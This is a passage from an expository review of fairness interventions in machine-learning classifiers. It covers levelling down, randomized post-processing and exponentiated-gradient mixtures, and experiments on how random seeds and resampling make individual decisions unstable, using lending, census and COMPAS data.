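Krco and colleagues propose a checklist called FRAME (FaiRness Arbitrariness and Multiplicity Evaluation) for comparing a fairer model with the one it would replace. It covers how many people's decisions change, whether the changes help or harm them, how acceptance rates shift, who is affected, and whether any subgroup still faces unequal rates. An auditor needs a set of records and both models' decisions on them, but doesn't need access to the inside of either model. The items have no correct answers, and the checklist doesn't rank methods.

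Interventions that adjust outputs usually changed the fewest decisions. But one of them, the reject option method, changed 47.7% of decisions on the Dutch data in the stability results, more than any other method.

On the Adult data, most of the methods for statistical parity worked mainly by rejecting men whom the original network had accepted. Some changes worked against parity by rejecting women or accepting men. These made up over 37% of the changes from exponentiated gradient and 15% of those from the learned representation. Krco and colleagues suggest that these changes may be side effects of larger changes that keep accuracy high.

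Models with similar accuracy and parity also accepted very different shares of applicants. The reject option method accepted about 9% of both men and women, while the learned representation accepted between 17% and 18% of each. The choice of method could therefore almost double an applicant's chance of being accepted.

Krco and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished the people affected by one method from those affected by another. In one comparison, the women affected by the learned representation differed from those affected by adversarial debiasing mainly in marital status, family relationships and education. But these features changed when the researchers retrained the methods, so neither method had a consistent policy that a bank could explain to applicants.

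Acceptance rates that were equal overall also differed widely by sex among younger people. Under nearly all the interventions for statistical parity, one sex's acceptance rate in the youngest fifth of the Adult data was less than half the other's.

Most methods tended to change decisions about people near the original network's threshold, as one would expect of methods that try to preserve accuracy. But this tendency does not determine which of those people receive a different decision.

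### Parity through irrelevant features

Some interventions don't use group membership to make decisions, so they have to close the gap in acceptance rates through features that correlate with group membership. Lipton and colleagues show this with artificial hiring data on the work experience and hair length of 2,000 people. A model trained for accuracy hires on experience and favors men, who have more of it on average. When the training also penalizes the gap in hiring rates, the model gives weight to hair length because women tend to have longer hair. The hiring rates end up within about 5% of each other, but the model now rejects some experienced women with short hair and accepts some less experienced men with long hair.

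A similar effect appeared in data on graduate admissions. The intervention moved 43 students from admission to rejection, and five of them were women, the group it was meant to help.

A hiring decision based on hair length is predictable, unlike one based on a random seed, but it is still arbitrary in the sense used here because nobody has justified hair length as a reason to hire someone. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) adds that such methods may amplify the injustice they target through the incentives they create.

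Goethals, Favier and Calders (2024) prove in *Reranking individuals* that if the original scores already rank the members of each group correctly, the best fair decisions need only a suitable threshold for each group. Suppose the scores for women are 10% too low at every level of education. A lower threshold for women corrects this without changing how women rank against each other. Reordering them makes sense only if the scores are also biased against some women relative to others, so a developer whose method does this should have evidence of such bias.

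### Parity by making one group worse off

In tests by Krco and colleagues, the reject option method nearly equalized acceptance rates on the Adult data without raising either group's rate. It cut the rate for men from 27.9% to 9.3% and left the rate for women at 8.8%. On the Dutch, COMPAS and bank data, it also cut the advantaged group's rate and left the disadvantaged group's unchanged. This may depend on the version Krco and colleagues used, because Long and colleagues describe a reject option method that also gives favorable decisions to the disadvantaged group.

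Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use the term "levelling down" for cases where a method harms the better-off group only to close the gap, without benefiting the worse-off group. Their example is a cancer screening model that misses more cases among Black patients than among white patients. Developers can lower the risk threshold for flagging Black patients, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. If a gap remains, they can close it by flagging fewer white patients, which leaves more white patients undiagnosed without helping any Black patient.

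Part of the reason is that parity requires groups to have equal rates but doesn't specify what the rate should be. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) gives an example from Lending Club, an online lender. Before the fairness constraint was applied, the model predicted default 2.78 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. Afterwards, it predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income quarter, and the ratio fell to 0.97.

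The most accurate solution under parity usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's, so it also tends to make the better-off group worse off. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern with two widely used toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They concede that the pattern doesn't show whether the losses were necessary. They also object that fairness reports often give only the gap between groups, which hides any loss.

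Larger tests suggest that pure levelling down is uncommon on tabular data. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight methods to each of 32 prediction tasks, for 256 combinations. The privileged group's acceptance rate fell significantly in 52% of them. The unprivileged group's rate rose significantly in 64% and fell in 3%. Chen and colleagues therefore describe the usual result as zero-sum, whereas earlier studies of image classification found that every group did worse.

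The privileged group's losses may still be avoidable. When Chen and colleagues applied the best-performing method only to the unprivileged group, that group gained and the privileged group kept its existing benefits. The overall acceptance rate was only about one percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. But a lender with a fixed number of loans can't accept more people from one group without accepting fewer from the other.

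Moral philosophers have long debated a similar objection, that valuing equality alone counts making everyone equally badly off as an improvement in at least one respect. Most egalitarians avoid this by also valuing welfare. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose that machine learning developers make a comparable change by setting a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. If the bank in the first example had to accept at least six of the ten women and six of the ten men, it could no longer meet the requirement by rejecting men. That would rule out 51 of the 66 options, but the bank would still have 15 ways to choose two more women to accept.

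## Randomness inside fairness algorithms

A bank that has to change some decisions to equalize group rates needs a way to choose which ones. Some fairness interventions choose at random. In others, chance only affects how the model is trained.

If the randomness is in training, each run produces a different model, but the bank will always get the same decision for an applicant like Dana from any one model. Keeping one trained model therefore removes this variation. It doesn't help if the randomness is in prediction, because the bank can submit the same application to the same model twice and get two different decisions.

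| Intervention | What it alters | Chance at training | Chance at prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | data | in the model trained afterwards | none |
| Learned representation | data | in the representation and in the model trained on it | none |
| Adversarial debiasing | training | in the initial weights and the order of the records | none |
| Exponentiated gradient | training | only in the underlying learner | random choice of classifier |
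| Equalized-odds post-processing | outputs | only in the original model | random flips or thresholds |
| Reject option | outputs | only in the original model | none |

### The equalized-odds lottery

The simplest method from Hardt and colleagues uses only a model's yes-or-no prediction and the person's group. For each of two groups, it sets the probability of accepting someone the model would accept and the probability of accepting someone the model would reject. The group rates and the expected errors are linear in these four probabilities, so a linear program finds the best values.

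Suppose half of each group would repay and both kinds of error cost the same. The model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in group A, and 0.6 and 0.2 in group B. The best rates that both groups can reach are B's, so the method leaves B's decisions alone and changes A's. If p is the probability of accepting A's predicted positives and q the probability of accepting A's predicted negatives, the two conditions are

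0.8p + 0.2q = 0.6 and 0.2p + 0.8q = 0.2,

which give p = 0.733 and q = 0.067.

With 300 people in A, the model alone would accept 120 people who would repay and 30 who would default. The lottery rejects 40 of these 150, on average 32 who would repay and 8 who would default. It also accepts 10 of the 150 people the model would reject, on average 2 who would repay and 8 who would default. A then has, on average, 90 accepted people who would repay and 30 who would default, which matches B's rates. Errors in A rise from 60 to 90 without benefiting anyone in B.

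The lottery rejects 27% of the people in A whom the model would accept. If the bank draws again for one of them, using the same model, the two results differ with probability 2 × 0.733 × 0.267, or 39%. For someone the model would reject, the probability is 12%.

Rejecting the 40 people with the lowest scores would not satisfy equalized odds, because they would include more than their share of defaulters. If 25 of them would repay and 15 would default, A's true positive rate would be 0.63 and its false positive rate would be 0.10, which is too low to match B's. Equalized odds here requires less accurate decisions about A, and a lottery makes them less accurate by ignoring information that the bank has.

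### Lotteries with two thresholds

When the bank has scores as well as predictions, it can limit the lottery to fewer people by choosing at random between two thresholds. The draw then affects only people whose scores fall between the two.

Which group's decisions are randomized depends on the groups' ROC curves. A group's ROC curve plots its true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold moves, and equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point. The best points that both groups can reach lie on the lower of the two curves. The group with the lower curve can usually reach such a point with a fixed threshold, but the group that the model predicts better needs a random threshold.

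Post-processing with random predictions is appealing because it can always satisfy equalized odds without making the predictor useless. *Attainability and Optimality* (2022) proves this, assuming that the features carry some information about the outcome and that the original model uses some of it.

An example in the documentation of Fairlearn, one of the most widely used fairness toolkits, shows that randomness can be confined to a narrow range of scores. For women, the fitted rule uses a threshold of 0.110 with probability 0.628 and a threshold of 0.096 with probability 0.371. A woman with a score of 0.10 therefore gets a positive prediction 37% of the time, and two draws for her give different predictions 47% of the time. Women with scores outside that range always get the same prediction. The rule for men also has two thresholds, but it uses one of them 99.7% of the time.

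IBM's toolkit, AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), uses the version without scores. Its *eq_odds_postprocessing.py* (2018) shuffles the list of people in a group whom the model would accept and rejects a fixed share from the top. It then shuffles the people the model would reject and accepts a fixed share of them. Every draw therefore changes the same number of decisions, but which people are affected varies. *Equalized Odds Debiasing* in the R package mlr3fairness similarly flips a random subset of predictions, using probabilities computed in advance.

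IBM's code also rounds the number of changes down, so a person's chances depend on how many applications the bank processes together. In the example above, the code rejects one of four predicted positives from A, but it would reject none if the batch contained three or fewer. A bank that processed applications one at a time would never change a decision at random, so the groups' rates would stay unequal.

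### Exponentiated gradient as a game

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) treats fair training as a game between two players, played in rounds. In each round, the first player, called the learner, picks the classifier with the lowest sum of errors and penalties for unfairness. The second player then adjusts the penalties, raising them where the classifier breaks the constraint. For statistical parity, a penalty is added for accepting someone from the group with the higher acceptance rate. The learner can therefore be any standard algorithm that accepts different weights for different training records.

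The four-bin example shows why this game has no single winning classifier. Suppose the limit on the acceptance gap is now 0.2. The only fixed cutoffs that comply accept nobody or accept everyone, and each makes ten errors. Let the penalty be some number of errors for every 0.1 of gap.

| Penalty per 0.1 of gap | Learner's best choice | Gap | What happens to the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | accept bins 3 and 4 | 0.4 | rises |
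| 1 to 1.67 | accept bin 4 only, or bins 2 to 4 | 0.3 | rises |
| above 1.67 | accept nobody, or everyone | 0 | falls |

The penalty settles around 1.67, where the learner alternates between rules with a gap of 0.3 and rules with no gap. The algorithm averages all the rounds and returns a set of rules with a weight on each. After many rounds, about two-thirds of the weight is on rules with a gap of 0.3 and one-third on rules with no gap. On average, the mixture has a gap of 0.2 and makes 6.67 errors, a third fewer than the best fixed cutoff that meets the fairness constraint.

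The best mixture isn't unique, as with random thresholds for equalized odds. It puts a third of its weight on rules with no gap. That third can go to accepting nobody, which gives the strongest applicants a one in three chance of rejection, or to accepting everyone, which guarantees them a loan. The bank's mixture depends on how the learner breaks ties.

The algorithm itself makes no random choices during training, so if the learner is deterministic, two runs on the same records return the same mixture. Agarwal and colleagues guarantee that the mixture has close to the lowest possible error under the chosen constraint, up to a statistical error that shrinks with more data. Unlike equalized-odds post-processing, the method doesn't require an applicant's group to make a prediction.

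When the bank applies the mixture, Fairlearn picks a classifier at random, according to the weights, to make each prediction, so it can use different classifiers for different people. Its documentation warns that repeated calls with the same data may give different answers and describes this as intended. AIF360's version wraps the Fairlearn code, according to the toolkit's *demo exponentiated gradient reduction.ipynb*.

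Drawing a separate cutoff for each applicant helps keep the group rates close to their targets. If the bank drew one cutoff for everybody, the gap in the bins would be either 0.3 or zero, and would average 0.2 only over many draws. But with separate draws, two applicants with identical records can get different decisions on the same day.

### Whether the draw explains the unstable decisions

When Krco and colleagues ran exponentiated gradient ten times on the Adult data, almost none of its changes to predictions occurred in every run. Randomly drawing a classifier from the mixture for each prediction could produce this pattern even if training returned the same mixture every time. A mixture of two roughly equally weighted classifiers would be enough if they gave different predictions for 36% of people.

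The draw could also explain why the method was stable on COMPAS under statistical parity but not under equalized odds. Retraining would probably cause variation under both constraints, but a mixture can put almost all its weight on one classifier under one constraint and divide it between several under another. Adversarial debiasing and the learned representation also involve retraining, yet on the Adult data they repeated far more of their changes across runs.

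But the draw is only a likely cause of the instability. Each of the ten runs included both a new fit and new predictions, so the figures can't separate their effects. Some evidence also suggests that the draw isn't the main cause. Long and colleagues plot the probabilities that the method assigns and find most of them close to 0 or 1, so a draw would rarely change the prediction in those cases. Their plot may not be typical of the mixtures in the other study. A bank could settle the question for its own data by fitting one mixture and predicting ten times, then fitting ten mixtures and comparing their probabilities.

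Long and colleagues measured score spread on these probabilities instead of on drawn decisions, so the spread they report for exponentiated gradient comes from differences between trained mixtures. A bank using the toolkit's ordinary predictions would also have variation from the random draws.

### Interventions with no draw at prediction

Reject-option classification changes decisions in a band around the threshold, where the model is least certain. In the version that Long and colleagues describe, everyone in the band who belongs to the disadvantaged group gets the favorable outcome, and everyone in it from the privileged group gets the unfavorable one. The rule is not random, but any instability in the scores carries over into the decisions.

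Suppose the band runs from 0.4 to 0.6. If Dana belongs to the disadvantaged group, she now needs a score of 0.4, and nine of her ten models accept her instead of six, which raises her self-consistency from 0.47 to 0.80. If she belongs to the privileged group, she needs a score above 0.6, so four models accept her and her self-consistency stays at 0.47. The rule in effect gives each group its own threshold, so outcomes now depend on the seed for people who score near 0.4 in the disadvantaged group or near 0.6 in the privileged group, including some whose outcomes were stable before.

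The band can also be wide. Krco and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.86 on the Adult data and 0.92 on the Dutch data to reach the fairness levels of the other methods, so the rule applied to many people about whom the model was fairly certain.

Chzhen, Denis and others proposed a related method in 2019, which Long and colleagues call Leveraging. To equalize true positive rates across groups, it learns scores from labeled records, then uses unlabeled records to set a threshold for each group. Like the reject option, it returns 0 or 1 directly, and it always gives the same answer for the same scores and records. Retraining the underlying model can still move a person across the threshold.

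Adversarial debiasing trains two networks together. One predicts the outcome, and the other predicts the applicant's group from the first network's predictions or from one of its internal layers. Training penalizes the first network when the second succeeds. After training, a bank uses only the first network, which always gives the same applicant the same answer. But training with a different random seed changes the initial weights and the order of the records, which can produce a network that hides the group in a different way.

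Learning a fair representation can introduce randomness twice, first when the method replaces each person's features with an encoding and again when the developer trains an ordinary model on the encodings. Krco and colleagues fitted the encoding for the Adult data with a weight of 0.01 on reconstructing the original features, 10 on predicting the outcome and 15 on fairness. With so little weight on preserving the features, quite different encodings may do about equally well. In their tests, the number of decisions changed by this method and by adversarial debiasing also varied the most from run to run.

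The order of the training records may affect group fairness more than the initial weights do. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that reshuffling the data caused most of the variation in fairness between runs of the same neural network. Fairness scores even changed considerably between consecutive passes through the data, so stopping one pass later could change a model's fairness. But the networks in that research had no fairness intervention. The initial weights often matter more for accuracy, so fixing only one source of randomness may leave much of the variation in place.

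### What a fixed seed does

Toolkits let developers fix the seed for random predictions. AIF360's documentation describes the seed as a way to make predictions repeatable, and error_parity, a toolkit for equalized odds, includes one for reproducibility. If Dana complains, the bank can rerun the lottery with the same seed and confirm that it rejected her. But the bank would have accepted her with another seed, and its choice of seed had nothing to do with her application.

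Even with a fixed seed, Dana's result may depend on Dana's position in the file. IBM's code restarts the random number generator at every call, so the same seed and the same number of people in each list always produce the same shuffle. The shuffle selects positions in the file, so if an employee sorts the file by surname instead of by date, the lottery can reject a different 40 people from A, even though the seed, the model and the applicants are the same.

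Repeatability still has practical value. It lets an auditor check that the bank ran the lottery as it said it did. A bank that commits to a seed before seeing the applications also can't try several seeds and keep the one that favors particular people. And unless each applicant's result stays fixed, rejected applicants could apply again for a new draw. In the example, someone from A whom the model would accept has a 73% chance of getting a loan on the first attempt and a 93% chance within two attempts.

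### Deterministic alternatives

A bank can replace the draw with a fixed formula, called a hash function, that turns an application number into a value between 0 and 1. It would then accept A's predicted positives when the value is below 0.733. Each application would always get the same answer. The group rates would stay close to their targets in a large population if application numbers are unrelated to repayment. But the bank would reject some applicants because of their application numbers, which are no better a reason to refuse a loan than hair length.

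Rounding the probabilities removes the lottery but can undo the intervention. If the bank accepts everyone whose probability of acceptance is at least 0.5, all of A's predicted positives get loans, because their probability is 0.733, and all of A's predicted negatives are rejected. These are the original model's decisions, so the original gap returns.

Agarwal and colleagues offer grid search as a deterministic version of their method. The developer tries a range of fixed penalties, trains one classifier for each and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. In the bins, with a limit of 0.2, the bank would have to choose between a cutoff with ten errors and one with a gap of 0.3. On real data, grid search sometimes failed to reach the lowest disparities on the training data, but its results on test data closely matched those of the random mixture.

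Grid search takes much more computation as the number of groups grows. With two groups, the developer varies one penalty for statistical parity and two for equalized odds. With four groups, these numbers rise to three and six, which Agarwal and colleagues consider too many for grid search. *FIFA* (2022) notes that developers still prefer grid search for large models because the random mixture requires storing every intermediate model. The final choice can be arbitrary if several classifiers on the grid do equally well, but the developer makes it once and can give a reason for it.

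A looser constraint also reduces the need for a lottery. error_parity lets the developer set how far apart the groups' rates may be. With a tolerance of 0.1 in the worked example, the bank would need to reject only 12.5% of A's predicted positives at random, and it would not have to accept any predicted negatives. With a tolerance of 0.2, the original model would meet the constraint without changes.

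If the constraint requires only equal true positive rates, the lottery is unnecessary with continuous scores but still necessary with yes-or-no predictions. To equalize the rates in the worked example, the bank would have to reject a random quarter of A's predicted positives or accept a random half of B's predicted negatives.

Equalized odds sometimes needs no lottery. Hardt and colleagues show that fixed thresholds are enough when the groups' ROC curves coincide, even if the threshold for a given point on the curve is 0.5 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the curves only cross, fixed thresholds can satisfy equalized odds at the crossing point, but the balance of errors there may be poor. Collecting better data on the group that the model predicts less well could bring the curves closer together, which would reduce both errors and the number of decisions made by lottery.

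Fairlearn's documentation states that many definitions of fairness require randomized predictions. This is too strong where fixed group thresholds are enough, but recent methods still use randomness. Jiang and Dobriban's 2025 method randomizes over thresholds. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) extends the game between learner and penalties to decisions with more than two outcomes, and uses randomized classifiers to guarantee that the game has an equilibrium. By contrast, Singh and Castillo's search method for prison risk scores returns fixed scoring rules, which give the same person the same score every time.

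## Experiments on whether fairness methods increase disagreement

Long and colleagues tested whether fairness interventions make models disagree more about individuals. On three datasets, they trained ten models that differed only in the random seed and applied an intervention to each. They measured how much each person's score varied across the ten models before and after the intervention.

| Dataset | Records used | What the model predicts | Groups |
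|---|---|---|---|
| HSLS, a study of US high schools | 14,509 students | ninth-grade marks above or below the median | white, non-white |
| ENEM, Brazil's college entrance exam | 50,000, sampled from 1.4 million | humanities score above or below the median | white or Asian, other |
| Adult, US census records | full dataset | income above $50,000 a year | men, women |

They trained three types of model on each dataset. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of a person's features into a probability. A random forest averages many decision trees, and gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The forests had only ten trees, so they probably varied more from seed to seed than larger forests would.

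The interventions were exponentiated gradient, the reject option, equalized-odds post-processing, Leveraging and Fair Projection, which replaces a trained model with the closest one that meets the constraint. Long and colleagues sorted the resulting models into an eight-by-eight grid by accuracy and mean equalized odds gap, then measured disagreement among models in the same cell so that they compared only models similar on both measures.

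On ENEM, the interventions achieved a very good tradeoff between the gap and accuracy, cutting the gap from 0.28 to 0.04 while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. But under exponentiated gradient and the reject option, the spread of scores fell for the half of people whose scores were steadier and rose sharply for the other half.

On a student-performance task with random forests, about half of the students received consistent predictions after the intervention, and about 20% received predictions comparable to a coin flip. With all three types of model, the spread in predictions for the least stable people reached about 0.5. For ten models that return only 0 or 1, a spread that large means at least three disagree with the rest.

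Leveraging was an exception on ENEM. Its models agreed about 90% of people, and Long and colleagues did not consider the remaining disagreement a concern.

### Hard outputs and soft scores

Some of the increase occurs because exponentiated gradient and the reject option mostly return values at or near 0 or 1, while the original models' scores follow a bell curve. If ten models return only 0 or 1, a person's spread is zero when they all agree and at least 0.32 when they don't. Converting ordinary scores to 0 or 1 therefore lowers the spread for people whose models agree and usually raises it for everyone else. This pattern appears on ENEM, and, as with Dana's scores, it can appear even when no decisions change.

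As Omar's case showed, a small spread in the original scores also doesn't mean that the original models agreed, and they can disagree much more than they did about him. Suppose an applicant's scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.52 and a spread of 0.05. About 66% of models would accept her, which gives a self-consistency of only 0.55. On ENEM, where the original models were right only 67% of the time, many people may have scores this close to the threshold.

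To deal with this, Long and colleagues added a control in which they converted the original models' scores to 0 or 1 before measuring the spread. The first version of their paper, *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), reported the same coin-flip result without this control. They set aside the students whose outputs hardly varied both before and after the intervention. In the largest group of remaining students, all ten original models agreed about each student, so the spread was zero. After the intervention, the group's median spread was about 0.15. They conclude that conversion to 0 or 1 may explain some of the increase but certainly not all.

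The control is not decisive, because it appears to reverse the original mismatch by comparing hard outputs before the intervention with soft scores after it. The spread of ten outputs of 0 or 1 is either zero or at least 0.32, so a median of 0.15 suggests that the fair models' outputs were still probabilities. Ruth's ten models all accept her, so her spread is zero after their scores are converted to 0 or 1. If an intervention left her scores exactly as they were, such a comparison would still show an increase from zero to 0.16.

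Whether a spread of 0.15 affects anyone depends on how the bank uses the scores. Suppose nine fair models give an applicant a score of 1.00 and the tenth gives her 0.53, for a spread of about 0.15. If the bank uses a threshold of 0.5, all ten accept her. But if it instead draws a classifier at random from exponentiated gradient's mixture, the tenth model rejects her 47% of the time.

Long and colleagues also report one comparison that uses hard outputs for both the original models and the reject option. In it, the reject option left the gap at 0.26, about the same as in the original models, and the spread was also largely the same, as expected if the method changed few decisions. Repeating the comparison with the gap reduced to 0.04 would be a much better test of whether the reject option adds disagreement.

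### Strict limits, loose limits and different algorithms

Long and colleagues trained one set of exponentiated-gradient models with a strict limit on the gap between groups and another with a loose limit. Disagreement hardly differed between the two sets, which suggests that the choice of algorithm affects disagreement more than the strictness of the constraint does.

This isn't conclusive, because two limits that both rule out the original model can lead to similar disagreement even if the constraint causes it. In the four-bin example, the best cutoff has an acceptance gap of 0.4, and any limit from 0.3 to just under 0.4 leaves the same two rules tied. All of the disagreement appears once the limit rules out the best cutoff, so tightening the limit from 0.39 to 0.30 adds none.

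Comparing algorithms at the same level of fairness gives stronger evidence.

| What varies | What stays about the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of the limit | algorithm (exponentiated gradient) | little difference in spread |
| Algorithm, on ENEM | accuracy and gap | Leveraging's models agree about 90% of people, while spread rises sharply for half of people under two other methods |
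| Type of original model | algorithm (Leveraging) | with gradient boosting and logistic regression, spread is similar to the original models'; with random forests, it reaches 0.5 for the least stable people |

Leveraging's models disagreed less than the others on ENEM, so models can be both accurate and fair on ENEM without disagreeing as much as the others did. Leveraging's models are probably more stable because the method only sets a threshold for each group, and there is often a single best choice of thresholds.

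The last row of the table shows that even a stable algorithm can't repair unstable scores, such as those from a random forest.

The ranking of algorithms may also depend on their settings. In a benchmark called FFB, a method called HSIC gave the best balance of fairness and usefulness. *Different Horses for Different Courses* (2024) criticizes FFB for testing only one setting of each method and for pooling results across datasets. Fairness scores are sensitive to those settings, and pooling can hide that a method works well on one dataset and badly on another. The same caution applies to conclusions about which algorithm produces the least disagreement.

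### Disagreement before any intervention

Cooper and colleagues found very unstable predictions without using any fairness interventions, which is the main challenge to the idea that these interventions cause the instability. For each task, they typically resampled the training data 101 times, trained a model on each sample and compared the models' predictions for the same people. They repeated this with ten train/test splits of the data.

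With random forests on COMPAS, about half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7, which means at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority about each of them. For nearly a quarter of defendants, the models split almost evenly.

These figures depend heavily on the type of model. When Cooper and colleagues used logistic regression on the same data, average self-consistency was 0.88. The random forests classified about 95% of their training records correctly, compared with a little over 70% for logistic regression, but the two were about equally accurate on new records. The forests had probably fitted peculiarities of each training sample, which would make their predictions change with the sample.

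The amount of data matters too. The South German Credit dataset had only 690 usable records, and average self-consistency was 0.77. Cooper and colleagues had to train about a million models to get stable estimates for it.

Predictions can also be less stable for some groups than for others. On the Adult data, most people had a self-consistency above 0.9 under random forests, but predictions for men were less stable than those for women. On COMPAS, the distribution of self-consistency was almost identical for white and non-white defendants. Cooper and colleagues rarely found a large difference between groups on other datasets.

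The quarter of COMPAS defendants with near coin-flip predictions before any intervention can't be compared directly with the 20% of students after one. The two figures come from different datasets, and resampling the records usually changes a model more than changing the seed does. A study of a fairness intervention therefore needs a baseline measured in the same way. If a bank finds that its fair models disagree about 20% of applicants, it can't attribute the disagreement to the fairness method until it knows how often the original models disagreed.

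Cooper and colleagues didn't test any fairness interventions, so their results don't contradict the claim that interventions add disagreement. They recommend improving accuracy first and then seeing how interventions can balance the benefits between groups. They warn that this second step could bring back variance and make predictions less self-consistent, and they leave the question to future research.

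### Whether the benchmarks were already close to fair

Cooper and colleagues also report that most of the standard datasets are close to fair once researchers account for unstable predictions. If that is right, a developer who imposes a fairness constraint on a model trained on one of these datasets may be correcting unfairness that arose by chance in one training run.

Two of the COMPAS models show how such an accident could happen. Both are random forests, with overall error rates of 37.4% and 37.6%. The first is wrong about 40.5% of non-white defendants and 31.5% of white defendants, so it looks biased against non-white defendants. The second is nearly the reverse, wrong about 35.2% of non-white defendants and 42.2% of white defendants. Across 100,100 logistic regressions, the average error rates for the two groups were 33.3% and 33.2%.

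A developer who happened to train the first model might conclude that the task needed a fairness intervention, while one who trained the second might apply the opposite correction. The direction of the correction would then be arbitrary. But a lender or a court usually uses one model, and if that model is unfair, the people subject to it gain nothing from other models that would have erred in the other direction.

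The claim that the datasets are close to fair is much weaker for equalized odds than for total error rates. In Cooper and colleagues' tables, the false positive and false negative rates for non-white COMPAS defendants are 14.8% and 18.5%, which add up to the total error rate of 33.3%. The rates that equalized odds compares can't add up this way, because the total error rate is a weighted average of them and must lie between them. The figures in the tables therefore appear to be shares of the whole group, although the text defines the rates in the standard way.

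This greatly affects the size of the gaps. The 2017 Texas mortgage data allow a conversion if the column labeled "PR" gives the percentage of each group with a positive prediction. The figures are averages for individual logistic regressions.

| | Hispanic or Latino | Not Hispanic or Latino |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, % of group | 64.7 | 78.0 |
| False positives, % of group | 5.6 | 6.2 |
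| False negatives, % of group | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| True outcome positive, % of group (calculated) | 71.0 | 79.7 |
| True positive rate, % (calculated) | 83.2 | 90.1 |
| False positive rate, % (calculated) | 19.3 | 30.5 |

The published gaps are 0.6 percentage points for false positives and 4.0 for false negatives. After conversion, they are about 11 and 7 points, for a mean equalized odds gap of 0.09. In the COMPAS records, roughly half of the non-white defendants and 40% of the white defendants reoffended. At those rates, conversion would increase the gap in false positives from about 2 points to 9, and the gap in false negatives from about 2 points to 15.

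Statistical parity also fails on the Texas data, where the groups' rates of positive predictions differ by 13.3 points. The gap was still at least 13 points when Cooper and colleagues combined many models, so unstable predictions can't explain it. The logistic regressions were also very consistent with each other. When Cooper and colleagues broke the same data down by sex, only about 1% of applicants had a self-consistency below 0.75.

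These error rates don't weaken the evidence that individual predictions are unstable, or the warning against judging a dataset by a handful of models. But a bank with data like the Texas records would still have to decide whether to reduce a real gap between groups, and determine whether doing so would make individual decisions less stable.

### Earlier evidence on seeds and group fairness

Before anyone measured how interventions affected individuals, researchers had noticed that group fairness results were hard to reproduce. *Different Horses for Different Courses* recounts that Friedler and colleagues (2019) compared a range of interventions and found meaningful differences in group fairness just from splitting the data differently into training and test records. According to Cooper and colleagues, a 2021 paper by Forde and others was among the first to point out that fairness research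 was overlooking this kind of variance.

*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) reviews several examples of the same problem in large neural networks. Soares and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could cause huge variation in the fairness of large language models. Sellam and colleagues trained 25 copies of BERT, a language model that developers often adapt into a classifier, with identical settings and different seeds. Fairness varied so much between the copies that the researchers questioned the value of common bias mitigation methods. Researchers who retested such methods on clinical texts found no statistically significant improvement after allowing for randomness in training.

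These studies measured gaps between groups, but the variation in a group's acceptance rate across seeds also gives a minimum for how many individual decisions changed. If one seed gives a group an acceptance rate of 40% and another gives it 45%, at least 5% of the group's members receive conflicting decisions. The true figure could be much higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the group rate.

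*On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* examined the source of the variation in networks without a fairness intervention. Long and colleagues summarize its explanation as volatile predictions for minority groups. A model has fewer records to learn from for a small group, and each changed decision has a larger effect on that group's rates. Five changed decisions can move the acceptance rate by ten percentage points in a group of 50, but by only half a point in a group of 1,000.

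Differences between seeds can be mistaken for the effect of a fairness intervention. Suppose a bank's original models have gaps between 0.05 and 0.15 depending on the seed. If the bank applies an intervention once and the gap falls from 0.12 to 0.08, retraining alone could explain the change. In that case, individual decisions would have changed without any lasting gain in group fairness. Long and colleagues avoid this problem on ENEM, where the fall from 0.28 to 0.04 appeared across ten seeds.

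### Other adjustments that change disagreement

Methods unrelated to group fairness can also make models disagree more. One is calibration, which adjusts scores so that, for example, about 70% of people with a score of 0.7 have the positive outcome. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* applied three calibration methods to sets of up to 20 models on nine credit datasets. Calibration reduced disagreement when the original scores were systematically off, but it could increase disagreement when they were already well calibrated, especially if the method was flexible and had few records to learn from.

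Fairness post-processing also fits an adjustment to each model separately, using a limited number of records. Chance features of those records can move a threshold and change decisions for people near it. Some of the disagreement after a fairness intervention could therefore come from fitting an adjustment, whether or not that adjustment enforces fairness.

Privacy protection can have the same effect. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) pairs the finding from Long and colleagues with one by Kulynych and colleagues (2023), who showed that improving privacy increases predictive multiplicity. They studied differentially private training, which adds noise to hide whether a particular person's record was in the training data. The cause of the extra disagreement is clearer here than it is for fairness.

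Some results suggest that fairness methods need not increase disagreement. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* also cites Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi (2021), who found that correcting unfairness only where models already disagreed removed almost all the bias. A bank that could do this would not have to change any decision on which its original models agreed. The prison risk scores that Singh and Castillo studied also agreed about most people despite meeting a fairness requirement, although these scores used fixed rules found by a search rather than by repeated training.

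Results may also differ between datasets and between measures of instability. *Exploring Predictive Arbitrariness as Unfairness via Predictive Multiplicity and Predictive Churn* compares disagreement among equally good models with churn, the share of predictions that change when a developer updates a model with new data. On real datasets, the two were different kinds of arbitrariness, and both depended strongly on the data and the model specification. Fair models that agree with each other could therefore still reverse many decisions when they are updated.

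### How to separate the constraint from the algorithm

Zhang and Chu group studies of unstable results by whether the fitted model, the analyst's choices or the records change. A test of fairness interventions as strict as their test of computer arithmetic would change one part of the procedure at a time and use the same records and ten seeds throughout.

| Models to compare | Difference that the comparison isolates |
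|---|---|
| Original models, and the same models after calibration | making any adjustment |
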